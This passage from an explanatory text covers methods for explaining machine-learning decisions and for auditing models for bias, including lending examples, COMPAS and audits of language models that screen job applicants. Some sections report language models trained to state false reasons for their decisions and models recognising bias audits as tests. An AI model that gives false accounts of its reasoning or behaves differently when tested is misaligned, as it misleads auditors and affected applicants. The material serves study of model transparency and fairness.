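M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The value v(S) is the network's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. In effect, the method reveals a person's inputs one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes when input i is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order.

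For the applicant who earns dollars and wants a loan in euros, the baseline is 0.5, the average prediction for all borrowers. Revealing either currency alone leaves the prediction at 0.5, because half of the people with that currency have a mismatch. Revealing the second one moves it to 0.9. Her income comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its contribution is

½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.2

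Her loan gets the same. For someone who earns and borrows in dollars, the second step lowers the prediction to 0.1, so each input gets −0.2.

| Borrower | Baseline | Income | Loan | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns dollars, borrows euros | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| Earns dollars, borrows dollars | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Both rows add up correctly, but the same dollar income counts against the first borrower and in favour of the second. The difference depends on whether the currencies match, which neither row shows. The first borrower might conclude that the bank counts dollar incomes against every borrower.

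Switching to another method of this type would not solve the problem. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions for dividing up a prediction. The contributions must add up to the prediction, missing inputs must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) write in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that neither LIME nor Shapley values separate an input's own effect from its interactions.

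With 20 inputs, an exact calculation needs v(S) for more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of sets. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but weights the sampled sets so that the fitted coefficients estimate the Shapley values. To estimate v(S), it usually fills in the unknown inputs from other people's records as if all inputs were independent. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old whose oldest bank account is 30 years old. Molnar and colleagues warn that explanations then depend on how the model behaves where it had little or no training data.

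### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have accepted the same person with £45,000. To find such a change, a computer keeps the network fixed and searches for the altered application x′ that minimises

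λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired prediction and d measures how far x′ is from the real application x. The computer raises λ and repeats the search until the prediction is close enough to y′. A search can miss the smallest change, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

Which change is smallest depends on d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. One student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39 had an above-average prediction. When d was the plain squared distance, the search cut the student's grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. For another student, it suggested a grade average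 of −1.6. Grades have a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance.

The recommended distance divides each change by how much that input typically varies, then adds up the results. It tends to alter only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short. For the first student, it left the grades the same and lowered the exam score to 34.

Counterfactuals handle the currency example better than Shapley values do. The dollar earner learns that the bank would have accepted her if she had asked for a loan in dollars, which is true and something she can act on. She doesn't learn that borrowing in dollars would hurt somebody paid in euros.

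### What a list of contributions leaves out

Very different models can produce the same list of contributions. A second network might add 0.2 to the risk for a dollar income or a euro loan, and subtract 0.2 for a euro income or a dollar loan. The applicant who earns dollars and wants a euro loan would again get a prediction of 0.9 and contributions of +0.2 and +0.2. If she switched to a dollar loan, her predicted risk would fall to 0.5 under this network, but to 0.1 under the first. She cannot tell from her Shapley values which network the bank uses.

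Shapley values may not show whether raising or lowering an input would help someone. In a model with one input, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the input is credit use, and an applicant who uses 80% of her credit gets a Shapley value of +0.3. If the model's risk curve is still rising at 80%, using slightly less credit would lower her predicted risk. If the curve peaked at 60% and is falling at 80%, using slightly less would raise it. Both curves can give her the same +0.3, so calculating the Shapley value more exactly would not show which case applies.

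Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove a related limit on summaries of a model that add up one curve per input. If the inputs are independent, the best such summary uses partial dependence curves, which show the model's average prediction at each value of one input. The variation it misses comes from interactions between inputs, and no other sum of curves can capture it. In the currency example, both curves are flat, so the best summary predicts 0.5 for everybody and captures none of the variation.

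To find out how much explanations miss on real data, they turned the explanations into models. For SHAP and LIME, they averaged each input's contributions over people with similar values of that input to get one curve per input, then added the curves to predict new cases. Apart from one constant, the explanation gets no further training, so a good score has to come from its content. The table shows the average AUC on their classification tasks, where the black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and neural networks.

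| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model of smooth curves (spline GAM), trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model, trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

A reader could learn almost as much about the outcome from the SHAP curves as from an additive model, whose curves also describe exactly how it works. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the extra 0.017 AUC that the bank gets from the black box to interactions, which the SHAP curves cannot show. Averaging discards some detail, because one person's SHAP values include a share of the interactions, as in the currency example.

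LIME did poorly partly because its coefficients were too small. Its curves reproduced 54% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions before rescaling and 76% after. This fits with an earlier test in which Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to readable models that used at most ten words per document. LIME found more than 90% of the words these models used. LIME can therefore be good at finding which inputs matter and still misstate how much they matter.

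Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether existing quality scores fell. Two scores that favor explanations concentrated on few inputs were higher for the damaged versions than for the intact ones. A bank that used such a score to choose an explanation method might choose a worse one.

Another approach replaces the list of contributions with rules, which can express interactions between inputs. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with random sets of if-then rules and repeatedly combines and alters the ones that best match a network's answers. On medical data, the final rules sometimes predicted better than the network, particularly for patients with unusual measurements. When that happens, a hospital can use the rules instead of the network.

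### Saliency maps and randomised networks

For image models, the most common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the output. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the model's score for a label such as "bird". People tend to judge the maps by eye, and a map that outlines the bird looks convincing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the map after each layer. A map that explains the network should change as the network loses what it learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a photo of a bird might be labelled "truck". The network memorised more than 95% of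 these labels but could only guess on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Simple gradient maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no network. Such a map could neatly outline the organs in a medical scan without showing a doctor anything about how the network reached its diagnosis.

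Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, produced maps that still looked like the bird after several layers had been randomized. But the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for "bird" might now count against it. Someone judging the maps by eye would have missed this.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. If an image contains one object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from its maps for a random one. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless, and passing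 either test shows only that a map responds to the network's training, not that the map is correct.

### Disagreement between methods

Since nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model, many analysts run several explanation methods and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

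The data scientists did not mind that the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared whether the methods chose the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, of which the simplest is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on four data sets and a range of models. One measure of agreement was the share of top inputs that two methods had in common, so two methods that shared three of their top five inputs scored 0.6. Disagreement was common for tables, text and images. The study also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method,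 or did not know what to do.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 random inputs that had nothing to do with the outcome, and it overfitted. SHAP picked out the inputs the model relied on. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures how much worse the predictions on test data become, rated every input as irrelevant. Both results were correct, because the model used the inputs but they did not improve its predictions on test data.

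*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and treats explanations as one of several signals for checking a model. With more agreement, analysts would less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but it would not make the explanations more accurate, since two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### Finding a cue nobody expected

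Explanations would be most valuable if they exposed a misleading pattern nobody had thought to look for, as the readable rules did with asthma. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The predictions included two mistakes: a husky in snow classified as a wolf, and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

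| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, although no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Snow was also an easy cue. Nearly half of the students suspected it without any explanation, and it fills a region of the picture that LIME can highlight.

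LIME explains an image by hiding patches, so it can only reveal cues that are confined to patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of patches explains the prediction. A medical network could similarly rely on the overall brightness of scans from one hospital, and the highlighted patches would give a doctor no reason to suspect it.

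Even when an explanation includes the misleading cue, somebody has to recognise it as misleading. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial inputs that predicted the outcome during development but not afterwards. LIME helped a simulated user pick the better of two models, but the researchers had programmed this user to distrust every artificial input. A loan officer who sees "postcode" in an explanation may not know whether to distrust it.

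### Reasons that a language model gives for itself

A language model can explain its decisions in words. For example, a bank that uses one to assess applications could ask it why it refused an applicant. But the model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match the computation that produced the decision.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this with 720 small language models whose real rules they knew because they had trained the models to follow them. Each model read a description with ten fields, for instance of a car, and answered yes or no according to a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models were also trained to give the true reason for each answer, and a third to give a false reason based on fields the rule did not use. The rest were not trained to give reasons.

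An automated investigator, built from two larger language models, then tried to work out each rule. It received ten of the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one explanation method. It wrote down a rule and used that rule to predict the model's answers in 90 other cases. The table shows how often its predictions were correct.

| What the investigator saw | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
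|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the models for their reasons worked at least as well as any method for looking inside them when those reasons were true, but was slightly worse than not asking when they were false. In practice, an investigator doesn't know whether a model is giving true reasons.

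Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how strongly each field affected the answer, and it helped regardless of the reasons the model gave. It improved accuracy by only four to six points, and it was better at finding which fields mattered than at recovering the exact rule. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues, many of the weaker methods mostly detected which field the model was reading, whether or not that field affected its decision.

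The rules were simple, but for those with four fields, even relevance patching reached only 60.8% when no reasons were trained. Always giving a rule's more common answer would score between 50% and 60%. Real models are probably harder to investigate, because they are larger and their rules are less tidy. But an investigator who could choose which cases to test, instead of receiving ten at random, might do better.

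### Why explanations can miss bias

An input to a bank's model may be a proxy for ethnicity, meaning that it carries much of the same information. The bank can then miss ethnic bias if it looks only at how much ethnicity itself contributed to each decision.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to ethnic group A and half to ethnic group B. Ninety percent of group A live in the north of a city, and 90% of group B live in the south. The network receives both ethnicity and postcode but uses only the postcode, predicting a default risk of 0.1 for the north and 0.3 for the south. The bank refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 0.2, so it refuses 90% of group B and 10% of group A.

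The usual Shapley calculation, which treats the inputs as independent, gives ethnicity a contribution of exactly zero for every applicant. This is correct, since changing only the recorded ethnicity would never change a prediction. But the zero is not evidence of equal treatment, because it does not reflect the ninefold difference in refusals.

Another version of Shapley values takes the correlation between ethnicity and postcode into account. Learning only that an applicant belongs to group B raises the expected prediction from 0.2 to 0.28, because she probably lives in the south. For a southern applicant from group B, this version gives ethnicity +0.04 and postcode +0.06. This reveals the association, but it also gives a contribution to ethnicity, which the network never uses. Molnar and colleagues note that the first version describes how the model works and the second describes associations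 in the data. Neither version gives the refusal rates, and an auditor needs to know which one the software calculated.

Counterfactuals can reveal bias in some cases and miss it in others. If the bank's explanations for some applicants include a change of race, the network's treatment of those applicants depends on race. In the law school example, two black students with low predictions would have needed both a higher exam score and a different race to get an average prediction. For the white students, changing the exam score was enough, so a reviewer who saw only their explanations would find no mention of race, although the same network had judged everyone. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

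A language model's stated reasons are even weaker evidence of how it reached a decision. The stated reason may be an applicant's irregular income when her name or writing style influenced the decision. Krishna and colleagues note that a model's owner can also manipulate explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair.

A more basic problem is that bias is a difference between groups, and an explanation of one decision contains no information about how the bank treated anyone else. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. Explanations become more useful once such an analysis has found a difference. In the example above, the Shapley values would lead the bank to the postcode.

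### Debugging models and contesting decisions

An incomplete explanation can still help developers, because they can check what it suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages in an online atheism group from those in a Christian one. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Removing many of these misleading words before training lowered accuracy on the held-out messages to 88.6% but raised it on the websites to 69.0%.

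A developer who looked only at the held-out messages would have chosen the worse classifier. Members of the public who saw explanations from both classifiers usually chose the better one. In another experiment, people with no knowledge of machine learning marked words in LIME's explanations that they thought the classifier should ignore. Three rounds took about eleven minutes per classifier and made it noticeably more accurate on the websites. The explanations did not have to be complete, because retraining the classifier and testing it on new data showed whether the suggestions were right.

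Wachter and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals can help people find errors in their records, and can give them grounds to contest a decision or something to change before they apply again. This works only if the bank tells the applicant about the right input. The applicant with five points on the card in the first section could have got her loan by having savings, by using less of her credit, or by not having missed a payment. If the bank has wrongly recorded the missed payment but mentions only the savings, she will not discover the error. For this reason among others, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, even when one is clearly the smallest change.

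## Testing a model's decisions for bias without looking inside

Anyone with a table of a model's past decisions can measure whether it treats two groups differently, and the test is the same for a points card as for a neural network. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), University of Pennsylvania computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes an AI audit as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals of that system", by probing it and measuring its outputs.

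To run the full test, an auditor needs to know what the model decided about each person, which group the person belongs to, and what the right decision would have been. One of these facts is often missing, so the auditor has to settle for a narrower test.

### One lender's decisions

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications from two groups. An applicant is qualified if she would repay the loan. Assume for now that the lender knows who is qualified, even among the people it refused.

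| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 2,000 | 400 |
| Approved applicants | 1,600 | 240 |
| Approved and qualified | 1,400 | 200 |

The usual fairness measures are all calculated from ratios of these numbers. A true positive here is a qualified applicant who gets a loan, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant who gets one.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
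|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved / all applicants | 20% | 12% |
| True positive rate | qualified and approved / qualified | 70% | 50% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and approved / unqualified | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Precision | qualified and approved / approved | 87.5% | 83.3% |

The ratio of the selection rates is 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US guidelines on hiring, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a procedure disadvantages a group. The rule compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In December 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).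 Before the EEOC issued the final rule, the National Law Review noted that, according to the EEOC, the rescission would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. The ratio is still a useful first check for lenders as well as employers.

The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. They differ partly because only 20% of group B's applicants are qualified, compared with 25% of group A's. If the lender had approved qualified and unqualified members of B at the same rates as their counterparts in A, it would have approved about 333 of them, or 16.7%, and passed with a ratio of 0.83. The rest of the gap arises because qualified members of B are less likely to get a loan than qualified members of A. At A's rate, another 80 qualified members of B would have got a loan.

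The model's precision is lower for group B, meaning that an approved member of B is slightly less likely to repay than an approved member of A. Nearly all of this gap comes from the smaller share of qualified applicants in group B, and hardly any from how the model treats them. If the lender had approved B's qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rates as A's, its precision for B would have been 84%, almost the same as now. The gap is therefore little evidence that the lender is too lenient towards B.

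### How much of a gap could be chance

Some of the 20-point gap in true positive rates could be luck, since another year's applicants would give slightly different figures. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is the measured difference plus or minus

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.053

The true gap is therefore probably between about 15 and 25 points, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

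If group B had only 20 qualified applicants and the lender approved ten of them, the measured gap would still be 20 points. But the margin of error would grow to about 22 points, so the interval would run from −2 to 42. The lender could be treating the groups equally, or it could be rejecting most of the qualified applicants in B whom it would have approved had they been in A. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 100 qualified applicants from B. More applicants from A would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

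An auditor can divide people only so finely before some groups become too small to test reliably. A lender with thousands of female applicants may have only a few dozen who are also over 60 and from a particular minority. Comparing many groups also creates false alarms. If an auditor makes 36 comparisons and no real differences exist, about two will still appear significant at the usual 5% level, on average. Careful auditors correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison.

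### Why fairness measures conflict

The measures in the lender's table constrain each other. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. For every true positive, a model has (1 − precision) / precision false positives, by the definition of precision. A group of N people contains N × p × TPR true positives, where TPR is the true positive rate, and N × (1 − p) people who are not qualified. Dividing the false positives by the unqualified people gives the false positive rate (FPR):

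FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

For group A, p is 0.25, precision is 0.875 and the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.7. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.333 × 0.143 × 0.7, or 3.3%, which matches the table. The false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the model misses, is 1 − TPR, so the formula links the base rate and precision to both kinds of error.

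Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that if two groups have different base rates and a model has the same precision for both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless it makes no false positives or no true positives. This follows from an identity that does not depend on how the model works, so it applies to a readable rule list as much as to a neural network. Better data or more training cannot remove the conflict unless they eliminate false positives.

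### The dispute over COMPAS

This result explains a public argument about COMPAS, the secret score for predicting new arrests. The news organisation ProPublica had no access to the formula, so it used public records to assemble the three kinds of data an outside test needs. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, took each defendant's race from the sheriff's records, and searched about 80,000 criminal records for new arrests. They matched people by name and date of birth, and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong in a check of 400 cases.

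COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk. A positive prediction here means higher risk, which is bad for the person, so a false positive is someone rated higher risk who was not arrested again within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
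| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the ratings had equal precision, meaning that a higher-risk rating corresponded to about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Another group of critics pointed out that this was also true of each individual score. Chouldechova confirmed both sides' figures.

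The base rates explain much of the gap. If COMPAS had a precision of 61% and a true positive rate of 63% for both groups, then by the identity its false positive rate would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones. A court could instead use a different cut-off for each group, so that both had a false positive rate of 32% and a true positive rate of 63%. Precision would then be about 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white ones, so a judge would have to interpret a higher-risk rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

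Changing the cut-off for everybody doesn't remove the imbalance. Chouldechova still found a large one at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. When ProPublica counted only the scores that COMPAS labels "high", Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

The arithmetic does not determine which measure a court should use. A judge deciding whether to detain somebody may care most about precision, the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance that someone like her is rated high risk. Chouldechova calculates the effect of unequal false positive rates under a simple hypothetical policy that gives everybody rated high risk a longer sentence. If that sentence were 12 months longer, Black defendants who would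 not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not, given ProPublica's false positive rates.

The scores were also not equally precise for every group. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with high-risk scores reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with high-risk scores did. A judge who treated a high-risk score the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

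The outcome data was also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a later reanalysis, found that an error in building the data set had inflated the share of people arrested again from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Changing only the name

An auditor who has no records can make up test cases. In a paired test, she submits two applications that are identical except for a detail that suggests the applicant's group, such as a name or a photograph, and compares the decisions. She needs no data on true outcomes, because equally qualified applicants should get the same decision, whichever decision is correct. She also chooses which group each application suggests, so she doesn't need the company to record applicants' groups.

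Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the two best-known experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans got about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, roughly 9.7% against 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points across about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, after allowing for differences between employers and occupations.

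Only the pairs with different decisions show any effect of the name. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2023, made different decisions for the two candidates in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs that Gao, Jiang and Yan gave it. It chose only the white candidate in 953 of these and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, each split decision would be like a coin toss, and the white candidate would win about 698 of them, give or take 37, which is far below 953.

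A model can pass a paired test and still treat groups unequally. The network in the last section that used only postcodes would give the same answer whatever the applicant's name, yet it refused 90% of one ethnic group and 10% of the other. The lender's table would show that difference. Of the two methods, though, only the paired test can show whether the lender reacted to ethnicity itself or to something correlated with it.

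### Photographs with known answers

An outsider can test a system that recognises something in photographs by collecting pictures of different people, labelling them and counting the system's mistakes. The best-known example is Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini's audit of three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. According to the review *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), each system performed differently for men and women and for lighter and darker skin, and the differences were larger between groups defined by both sex and skin colour.

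Average error rates by gender or skin tone alone can obscure which group has most of the errors. Suppose a system misclassifies 2% of lighter-skinned men, 4% of lighter-skinned women, 4% of darker-skinned men and 30% of darker-skinned women, and the test includes equal numbers of each. Three quarters of the errors fall on darker-skinned women, and no other group has an error rate above 4%. But the average error rate is 17% for women and 3% for men, and also 17% for darker and 3% for lighter skin. Someone who saw only these averages might think the system had a moderate problem with all women and all darker-skinned people.

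A follow-up audit used the same kind of combined groups to check whether companies had narrowed their gaps, and found disparities in other commercial systems as well. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Microsoft, a target of the first audit, and Amazon, a target of the second, both responded by releasing new versions and citing improvements. It also tested several companies again. Clarifai, the only one that hadn't been publicly audited for this task, had notably larger gaps between groups than its competitors. This suggests that publicity led the others to fix their systems, although a comparison with a single unaudited company can't rule out other reasons.

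Neither audit required knowledge of how the systems worked. But a company that knows the test in advance can improve on it without improving elsewhere, so a re-audit gives stronger evidence if it uses new photographs and other tasks.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers now use language models to read applications, and researchers test the models with the same paired method. The results differ, even on which group the models favour.

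In Gao, Jiang and Yan's audit, published in June 2026, 14 models judged invented candidates for 6,006 real entry-level job adverts. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. Only GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured white candidates. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black candidates by a statistically significant margin, from 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, though the two smallest gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of 12 newer models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

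The study interprets this as a reversal between generations of models, probably because developers changed how they train models to behave. Only one of the models tested predates 2024, so the evidence about the earlier generation is thin. The newer models also vary a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters had the largest gap in favour of Black candidates, while a larger Llama released four months later had almost none. Most gaps are also modest. A gap of 0.7 points means that seven candidates in every 1,000 would get a different answer because of their names. That is still unfair to those seven, and the number of people affected grows if thousands of employers use the same model.

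More realistic instructions can produce much larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as open models, then favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Simple instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work in tests without these details, but they no longer worked once the details were added.

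Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that models estimated higher salaries, on average, for men than for women with the same qualifications. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, without changing the work history, education or skills. Five models read every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

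However, these pairs differed in more than sex. One candidate appeared as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A human recruiter might also pay a technical lead more. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés, keeping the descriptions the same and changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave the man a higher salary in the role of the ordinary recruiter, but only one did in the role of the senior expert. Where these changes had a clear effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

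A model might favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when estimating pay, so testing one output for bias cannot show that another is unbiased. The output may also be text that influences a human decision. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 résumés under different names. The paper traced bias mainly to how the summaries evaluated the candidate, which an audit that only counts yes and no answers would not detect.

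### When the test itself affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined how much such results depend on the format of an audit's question. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications concerned jobs, loans and emergency medical care, and differed only in the applicant's name. Each model rated the applicants from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on them, and ranked them in groups of four.

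None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. For jobs, models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference too small to be significant after correction.

An audit that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it, so Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by planting artificial bias in the medical rankings. When they moved one group by half a position, the method measured a shift of 0.48 positions. When they moved the group by a tenth of a position, it measured 0.08, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true figure could have been zero. The method would therefore catch a large bias but could miss a small one. For job rankings, they collected enough extra data to rule out a penalty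 of more than about 0.05 positions, but they could not do the same for loans or medical care.

The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, about twice the largest effect of ethnicity in the same rankings, though the difference between the two effects could have been due to chance. An auditor who always listed white applicants first would have mistaken the effect of order for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In one extra test, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the groups had received different applications. When the comparison used the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

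Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four copies of one application under names from different ethnic groups, it ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equally whenever the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Either way, an auditor learns nothing from a tied set. Varying the quality of the applications makes the purpose harder to guess, and the auditor can then balance the names across many sets.

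A finding of no bias can also be unreliable because the test's cues to ethnicity are weak. A name suggests education and income as well as ethnicity, and a model may not infer the group the auditor intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnicity of applicants from a full profile, the models recognised at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 48% of the Native American ones. If a model doesn't notice that an applicant is Native American, equal treatment in the test is weak evidence of how it would treat applicants whose background is obvious.

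### Missing group labels

Calculating selection rates requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and many organisations do not record this. For six decades, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) used employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers to look for signs of discrimination. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop collecting this data.

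An auditor can guess group membership from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose she assigns 10% of the lender's qualified applicants from each group to the wrong one, regardless of whether they got a loan. Her "group B" then contains 360 people who belong there and 200 from group A, and its apparent true positive rate rises from 50% to 57%. Group A's falls slightly, to just under 70%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 12, although the lender's decisions haven't changed. The smaller group's rate is distorted more, because even a small share of a large group can be many people compared with the size of the smaller one.

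Leaving ethnicity out of the records does not stop a model from using proxies for it. It only stops the lender from noticing.

### Missing outcomes for rejected people

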